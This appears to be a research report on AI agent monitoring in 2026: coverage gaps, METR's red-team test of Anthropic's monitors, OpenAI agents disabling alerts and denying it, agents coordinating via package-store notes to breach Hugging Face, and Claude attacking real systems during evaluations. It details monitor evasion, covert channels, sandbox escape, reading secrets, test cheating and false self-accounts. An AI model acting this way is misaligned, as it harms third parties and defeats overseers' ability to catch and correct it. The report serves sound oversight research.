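The largest gap was in evaluations. In July 2026, Anthropic found roughly 141,000 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet by mistake, and in a few of them it had broken into real systems. (Anthropic used AI to search for these runs and later discovered that the search had missed some, including a fourth break-in.) thezvi reads the August report as claiming that automated monitoring of logged transcripts would reveal serious misbehaviour, and objects that Anthropic noticed these runs only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

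Monitors can only catch misbehaviour in the traffic they scan. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it scanned only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three runs out of 141,000 contained a break-in, a 1% sample would have had a 3% chance of including one. The accidental internet access was far more common, so even a small sample would have contained examples, though someone had to be looking for them.

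On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It didn't give new scan rates, so we can't update the table. It also added a faster check for risky tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the offline pipeline, nothing stops until a person acts.

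### What outsiders can check

According to GovAI, outsiders can't tell from the published figures how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring works. Both companies test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they wrote to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's August report seems to partly answer this objection, since thezvi found that it shows losses at the second stage.

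OpenAI's main evidence is that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, as well as others they hadn't. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. That seems likely, since the developers in the interview study rarely looked at an agent's reasoning.

GovAI recommends that companies publish or ensure five things:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment,
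- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to a person,
- the share of those that the person then escalates,
- the time between an attack and its detection,
- and synthetic attacks that resemble what a real one would look like.

The first three rates multiply. Suppose a company monitors a quarter of some type of traffic, its pipeline sends half of the attacks in that quarter to a person, and reviewers escalate four out of five of the attacks they see. Then one attack in ten leads to an escalation. Each rate looks tolerable alone, and a company that published only its reviewers' rate would look very good.

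The third number matters because a trained reviewer may not recognise an attack, as Anthropic's experience with its training environments suggests. These environments are the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged those in which a model could cheat, and a person had to rule on each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the problems were also arriving faster than staff could deal with them. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

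OpenAI's 30-minute figure comes closest to the fourth measure, but it describes how quickly serious cases go to a person once the monitor flags them. If the monitor is slow to flag a case, a person may still see it long after the attack. The usefulness of the second and third measures depends on the fifth, because a pipeline that catches every crude synthetic attack may still miss subtle ones.

GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about offline monitoring. The broadest outside review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored their agents. METR concluded that agents were plausibly able to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to keep it going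 against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and that a determined insider could disable or fool them. Its executive summary doesn't give the share of agent activity that any of the four companies monitors. METR also tried to avoid comparing the companies, so we know that at least one has weaker monitoring than another, but not which. The companies could redact non-public information or quietly drop out before approving its use. METR acknowledges these limits and says that it depends on good relations with the companies.

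In a separate exercise in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its agent monitoring by playing the role of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this person got past the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic's report, as thezvi quotes it, says the weaknesses METR found were new but less severe than the worst ones the company already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then realised it meant the company had been operating with worse weaknesses.

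METR says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model has to plan somewhere, and the monitor can normally read that planning.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want visits like this to become permanent. Outside evaluators would get about the same access as employees who do similar work. They would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people review the flags properly. They would also publish detailed reports at least every three months, from which the company could remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings. These reports would supply most of GovAI's missing numbers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting evaluators, but the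 assessments so far have been short and narrow. The one at Anthropic involved a single person, and the one at OpenAI after the July 2026 incident lasted six days on site.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which an agent had interfered with the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work. In the first, on October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Earlier, while searching old Slack messages, it had been told not to send any. The agent decided that this instruction also covered automatic alerts to the security team and disabled them, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

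The second case involved GPT-6 Astra. An agent was moving a program to a new setup, using existing code as a template. It removed the program's connection to the monitor to match that code, then told the user that it hadn't. The Pulse of NH reports that OpenAI discovered this on October 6, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that it happened on that day. Neither article explains whether a monitor, a log or the user revealed the cases. This matters because a user who believed the agent's denial would have had no reason to look further.

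OpenAI didn't rate either case among its most severe. It said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents could plausibly have just taken their instructions too literally, as agents often do. The false denial is harder to explain that way, though agents also misreport work that has nothing to do with monitoring.

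The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. This is a problem for every coverage figure in this field because a company can only calculate coverage for traffic it knows about. If an agent starts a program that is neither monitored nor logged, the reported percentage doesn't change.

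OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder to disable. One way is to run the monitor on the company's own servers, which all prompts and outputs pass through. An agent can't edit the monitor there, so it would keep working however the agent changed a program's code. Anthropic is building server-level controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls might have prevented the case of the deleted jobs.

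### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's two agents presumably wrote down that they were considering keeping the safeguards, which is how we know about it. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's monitors also depends on models writing out their plans, which they still needed to do for hard tasks in early 2026. OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last.

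A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. In an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

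In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

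凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's test of how much a model can work out without writing anything down. AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them show any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

Forty minutes of maths is much less than three weeks of testing a monitor for weaknesses, so a model with an elaborate plan would probably still have to write some of it down. Deciding to switch off a failing test takes far less thought, so a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning could start to miss small misdeeds well before it misses big ones.

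Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. On reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about what to write in 60.9% of OpenAI's tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI found that models still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words, and long agent sessions can run at least that long. Its tests gave models explicit instructions, and it has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

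The same Astra tests included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that the model misbehaves less, or that the monitor detects less of its misbehavior because the model can control its visible reasoning much better than the last one could. To tell which, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

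Monitors that look only at actions can miss things too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

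OpenAI gives its monitor both the agent's actions and its reasoning, but in one of AISI's tests, adding the reasoning made a monitor miss more violations. GPT-6.2 Astra had to identify simulated sessions in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI hasn't said how many sessions this was based on or why the reasoning made the results worse, and other studies have found that reasoning helps monitors notice problems they would otherwise miss. The agent's explanations may have convinced the monitor that nothing was wrong. To prevent this, Anthropic's auto mode removes the agent's prose before its classifier runs.

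AISI also says that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI has said it scans each session several times with different models, including older ones, which should help if they make different mistakes. A company could similarly run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, then pass on any session that either flags. The second filter would have more false alarms to remove, and people could still review only about 50 sessions a week.

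## The notes OpenAI's agents left in shared storage in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in Artifactory, a store the company ran so agents could download software packages. The agents were in training or taking tests, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. In July, hundreds of them used such notes to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had found the notes at least twice before then.

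### Three months, date by date

Most of the dates below come from the list of events in OpenAI's technical report. The last column shows which of five stages the notes had reached: kept, scanned, flagged, read by a person, or acted on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage the notes had reached |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes the first stray file to the store | Kept |
| May 12 | An agent asks other agents for a missing file | Kept |
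| Around May 26 | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Read by a person, at least in part |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Flagged indirectly, then read by a person |
| July 4–5 | The store fails, and responders take it offline | Kept in a preserved copy; responders act on the store, not the notes |
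| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | No further |
| July 8 | Agents start a new board in the rebuilt store | New notes kept |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | New notes kept |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems | New notes flagged indirectly |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and disables 311 repositories they had used for messages | Read and acted on |

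OpenAI's main text begins its account on May 8, when an agent accidentally left a file in the store, but its list of events has an agent writing a file there on April 20. On May 12, an agent in training needed a protein database file for its task but couldn't reach it. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a one-line note asking for an upload. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so they didn't have to break in.

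The amount of text wasn't the obstacle to human review in mid-May, because a line takes seconds to read. It had become the obstacle by July, when METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board.

A simple program could also have detected that something was wrong without interpreting the notes. OpenAI describes the April 20 file as the earliest confirmed write to that copy of the store in 2026. An alert for any file that an agent wrote there would have gone off three weeks before the first request. There were so few writes that the alert would probably have raised few false alarms.

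### Two sightings that went no further

OpenAI doesn't say which team saw the notes in late May, how many it read, or whether it told anyone. The team may not have had the power to stop the agents.

In the June sighting, the evaluation behind the network alert was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Responders worked out that its agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, or whom they advised.

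One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is supposed to produce hacking, so a responder who traced an odd network alert to the test could easily conclude that it was working as intended. But the test didn't call for isolated agents to exchange messages. Agents had also given themselves two administrator accounts in the store the evening before, and OpenAI mentions responders finding an unauthorised account only on July 5.

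By then, at least two groups of people had seen the board, but according to OpenAI, its existence and the significance of the agents' communication still "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The notes had twice reached the fourth stage and gone no further.

People had opened the notes, but the information didn't reach those deciding whether to restart the tests. More readers would not have fixed this, because the failure was in escalating the information as well as in reading it. If nobody had opened the notes, OpenAI could have looked for a better monitor or hired more reviewers.

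Each sighting may also have looked minor to the people who made it. The May team saw an agent posting on a board, and the June responders saw a strange side effect of one evaluation. Someone who knew about both would have realised that agents had been communicating for at least a month and that a quick fix was unlikely to stop them.

### A repair that cleared the board

The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to get that control. A rebuilt store was running early on July 6.

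The rebuild also cleared the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report. The company still had the old notes in the preserved copy, but it doesn't mention anyone reading them before the evaluations resumed on July 7. Anyone who read them would have found agents telling one another how to get onto the internet through the store.

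Agents had a new board running the next day. OpenAI points out that these agents had been trained while the earlier board existed. The repair removed the notes but not what the agents had learned from using them. Similarly, correcting a memory file doesn't correct the code that agents have already written from it.

On July 10, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the new board. Confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers about 19 hours later. Anyone at OpenAI who read the board in that time would have had a fair chance of preventing the break-in, but the only known readers were other agents. Some of them objected. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part, and another posted its refusal on the board. OpenAI does not report that any agent alerted a person.

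Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity around the store. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

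The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Why the monitors were not running

In March, OpenAI reported 99.9% coverage for internal coding, but the agents on the message board were not doing that kind of work. OpenAI explains in the technical report that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than research workloads.

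According to OpenAI's post, before the incident the monitors also covered many training runs of the company's most advanced models, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. The May notes came from training runs. OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors scanned those runs, so they could have scanned them and flagged nothing.

OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards for the evaluations so it could measure everything the models could do. That justifies removing a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, since a blocked agent scores lower, but it doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only reads the session and alerts a person if something looks wrong. Such a monitor wouldn't change the score unless somebody stopped the run. OpenAI doesn't give a separate reason for leaving it out. Cost may have played a part, because these agents produced an enormous amount of reasoning.

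Starting with coding agents was sensible if the tests were sealed off. An agent that edits the company's own code can do damage during ordinary work, while an agent in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) shouldn't be able to reach anything important. But the agents in these tests had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products, much more time to think, and some tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A team that reviewed the riskiest sessions first would have put these runs near the top.

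After the incident, OpenAI also found evidence when it scanned the transcripts of a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI could have scanned for this trend during the run.

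### A warning more than a day earlier

OpenAI says if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company bases this on tests in which it ran monitors over records from the incident and found them very effective at flagging related activity.

The result is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it's weaker evidence than a test on a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that tuning went into its current system, how many false alarms that system would have raised over those days, or which activity would have triggered the page. METR didn't check the claim because OpenAI's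 report was outside the scope of its investigation.

The timing is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 60 hours passed between the first message on the July board and the first leak from Hugging Face's servers. A page sent just over a day before the leak could therefore have come a day and a half after the board started. It would still have come before the agents posted the Hugging Face credentials, so it could have been early enough.

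However, the June 27 alert had already led responders to the earlier message board two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. Another alert would have helped only if responders had made a different decision. They might have done so if the alert came from a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, because it can show why the agents are acting as they are, whereas a network alert shows only that something is scanning the network. A responder who read that agents were planning to use stolen credentials would have found it much harder to treat the alert as a normal part of the test.

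### New alerts and the power to stop a run

OpenAI's changes deal with both the missing coverage and the decisions that followed an alert. As of August 26, 2026, some were in use and others were still plans:

| Change | Status in August 2026 | Where it might have made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors must read agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required, with deployment still expanding | July 8, when agents started the new board |
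| The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes, and pages them at any hour about the most severe cases | In use | July 8–10, before the breach |
| Paged staff can end an experiment, and should pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use | June 27, when responders found a real message board |
| The system ends an evaluation by itself if nobody answers the page | In development | Probably nowhere, as people responded to the known alerts |
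| Responders can halt all runs of one type across the company | In development | July 19, when they had to shut down ExploitGym |
| Written rules set out what staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a run | In development | Late May, and before the restart on July 7 |

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change for human review, because a run with a severe alert should now stop by default, unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On June 27, stopping the run required somebody to decide that the problem was serious enough. The June responders couldn't have shown that the alert was false, since they had found the board themselves.

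It is less certain that the rule would have applied to them. It covers the most severe alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning, but the June alert came from a network security tool. As far as we know, the people who noticed the board in May had no alert. Cases like theirs depend on the written escalation rules, which OpenAI was still drafting in August. OpenAI did list unauthorised coordination between agents as an example of behaviour that could require escalation.

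The July 19 response gives a sense of how much time the rule could save. If notifying staff had taken 30 minutes and their decision another 30, the pause would have come at 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

Stopping by default also means that a false alarm can now interrupt an expensive experiment, and researchers who lose a day's work that way will want the staff on call to clear alerts quickly. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags about training environments even without a 30-minute deadline. OpenAI could check for the same problem by planting realistic incidents and recording how often the staff on call pause the run, but it gave no such figures in August.

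OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would have helped with agents that went from a single compromised Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. It would also take the decision away from the reviewer, who would instead judge afterwards whether the system was right to stop the run.

### Criticism from outside

Reporters noticed that OpenAI's account had changed. Eastland covered a talk that two OpenAI staff members gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*. She reported that the message boards had gone undetected and that the outage in early July led OpenAI to discover that agents were reaching the internet. The report published three weeks later revealed the sightings in May and June. Axios concluded from it, in *OpenAI saw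 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post from the same day it wrote that they "should have". The post's wording fits the facts better, because responders had already found the board by June 27.

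Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarised the report as an admission that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were getting onto the internet. One team had known since then, but if OpenAI's account is right, the leaders who handled the July outage had not. The escalation rules are supposed to prevent this gap in knowledge. A fuller account would have to include what the team in May told other people, and when. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena, which Axios also reports, might eventually reveal that.

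In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticised the monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the evaluation. She also criticised the report for leaving out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the real messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

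The most serious criticism is that executives had been warned. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously and recognises that it needs to move faster.

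The emails were about monitoring in general, not the message board, so they don't contradict OpenAI's statement that incident leaders were unaware of it. But they make it less likely that better escalation would have been enough. Under the new rules, a report of a sighting like the one in May should reach someone who can stop the run, but that person may well let it continue if they are also responsible for a release date.

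Outsiders have also found activity that OpenAI's published account left out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were probing the site as early as May 13. OpenAI had disclosed only one part, the use of a stolen credential to look for a biology file. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach. That is possible, and staff might have taken an attack on another company more seriously than notes in their own package store. But they also noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and the training and tests continued.

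The agents left messages for each other on an outside wiki as well as in the package store. Fortune (2026) reports that they took over the wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. In its statement about the wiki, OpenAI said the episode was similar to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It didn't say when it had found out about the episode.

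## Reading agent records after an incident with AI help

After OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, someone had to review records that people had mostly left unread. OpenAI did some of this itself and invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate separately. The outsiders spent six days on site over three visits. The earlier estimate that reading the transcripts would take 68 working years was probably too low, because it assumed each was 2 million tokens long, and METR says they are often many millions.

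The three investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, or about $300 per transcript, but took no payment. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At that rate, a model could in principle read all 1,300 transcripts in under seven minutes, under the same assumption about length.

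### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation, and most of them never used the message board. For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain.

A search like this mainly finds what the searcher already knows about. To see how much it had missed, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the AI agents traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. By this point METR had already written a long draft, and had to warn in it that important events might be missing.

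OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which was to include every run of the evaluation from July 7 to 13 whose transcript contained the message board's address. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, they had about 1,300 transcripts. METR drew another 100 messages, and this time its AI agents found the exact action that had posted 93 of them and the likely author of six more, but couldn't explain the last one. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

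This is probably the part of the investigation that others should copy first. It needs only a small sample, and a person can check each match by comparing the message with the action. It works because the storage server kept the message and the harness separately kept the action that sent it. With only the transcripts, METR could not have measured how many were missing.

But tracing messages from the board can't reveal conversations held elsewhere. AI scans of the transcripts found agents passing files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. METR thinks these channels carried a small minority of the communication.

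### From 20 million entries to a few excerpts

The part of the package store that agents used as their main message board held about 20 million files and directories. Agents began their messages with "zz" because the tool they used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Filtering for that prefix left 1.2 million entries. METR also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate messages.

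Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Programs written with AI help reassembled the pieces, which left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. This required no judgment about what the files meant, and a file that opens correctly is good evidence that the program reassembled it properly.

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The investigators estimated those times from points where an agent happened to see the time, for example after asking the computer for the date. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, so the order of events close together could be wrong in places.

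To find out what the agents had done, METR ran 12 sweeps. In each one, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in chunks, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. It could send subagents to read particular transcripts in full, and it wrote up its conclusions for the investigators.

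The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with selected passages from many transcripts. An AI agent picked out most of the passages, but the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. They spoke to nine of those researchers in some depth.

METR used the sweeps to look for agents that tried to warn a person about the attack. It found between three and six that had briefly considered it and none that had done it, which nobody could have established by reading a few dozen excerpts. But a claim that something almost never happened depends heavily on the model's ability to detect it.

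### A thousand pages of AI analysis

METR's AI agents read the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages about them. At 400 words a page, reading a thousand pages would take one person about 28 hours, so three people could get through them in six days if they did little else. The investigators also had a report to write, and they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, including one that covered attempts to evade security checks.

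The analysis was also hard to check. Messages on the board made little sense without their context, and the AI agents' write-ups were often difficult to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. METR describes several mistakes:

- An AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't realise for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
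- One that had been told to look for anything interesting made many claims that didn't hold up, though it did find some good examples of conflict between agents.
- A classifier was so poor at telling two kinds of cheating apart that METR merged them in its charts.

Small changes in a definition could also change an estimate substantially. METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of cheating, were around 50%. Both could be reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

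More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI agent that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another AI agent to review the case, and it did worse, replying that the summariser might have made the behaviour sound too worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it.

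METR suspects that, as a result, its anecdotes may describe the agents too charitably or make their teamwork look more impressive than it was. An investigator can correct for this by reading the original passage, but only if the summary makes them suspicious enough to look.

METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. METR noticed no specific lies, but isn't confident it would have noticed any. One safeguard would be to have a model from another company read the same material. That would probably catch some honest mistakes too, but OpenAI might be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning.

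METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and the reading times support this. But it thinks a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. METR is also less confident in its account than it would be for an incident simple enough to investigate by hand.

Some of its findings are much better supported than others. The message count is based on text patterns and reassembled files, and random sampling supports the claim that few transcripts were missing. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier and could be somewhat off without changing the overall account. The explanation of why the agents joined in deserves the most caution because it relies most on passages that AI selected, even though METR quotes the agents' own words.

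### Anthropic's search, and the search after it

Anthropic, by contrast, didn't know whether there was an incident to investigate. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review of the 141,000 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found break-ins at three organisations within a day. In each case, Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

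The earliest of these dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic relied on an AI search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed some transcripts, including the record of the fourth break-in, which dated from January. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

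In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it broke into an unrelated third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information. No one at Anthropic found out for about seven months.

An outsider could not have learned from the July report that a set of transcripts was missing. As at OpenAI, the gap was discovered because someone else was going to examine the records. A company could get some of the same benefit by using billing or scheduling data to list every test it has run, then checking that the search covered each one.

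Anthropic then cast a much wider net, over roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and subagents' logs. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
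2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

At 10 minutes each, one person would have needed more than 750 working years to read even the 2%. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four again is somewhat reassuring. If the search caught only half of all serious incidents, it would have had a one in 16 chance of catching all four. But the four weren't a random sample, as this calculation assumes. All came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be easier to miss.

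The first stage matters most here, because Claude never saw the other 472 million transcripts. Keyword searches can miss a lot. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, identified 65 unsafe actions in agents' runs, such as deleting data that the task didn't require them to touch, and found that a keyword scan missed 77% of them. Anthropic's scan looked for web addresses, which are easier to recognise than unsafe actions. It was a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, but it reveals little about damage an agent did inside its own test environment without connecting to anything outside.

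Anthropic also ran monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. It reports that the monitors found various mistakes in how it had set up its sandboxes, and that models had used some of these mistakes without compromising any outside system.

### When the agent's explanation is wrong

Reviewers who find the right transcript still have to work out what happened in it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning and so had apparently attacked real systems by mistake.

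Anthropic has since withdrawn that interpretation. It now thinks that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment goes beyond reading. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public website, and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic tested the model's explanation in several ways:

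- It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so for about 1%.
- It restarted the run from key points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged this, but was about as likely to carry on. It abandoned its route to uploading the package only when a line in the results stated outright that the system was on the public internet.
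- It paused the run and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model admitted this 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that nobody running the test would read the answer.

A careful reader could have read the whole transcript and still reached the July conclusion, because the misleading part was the model's own account. Each of these tests has weaknesses too. For instance, the answers changed with the wording of the questions, and an edited transcript may make a model behave unusually. But all the tests suggest that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

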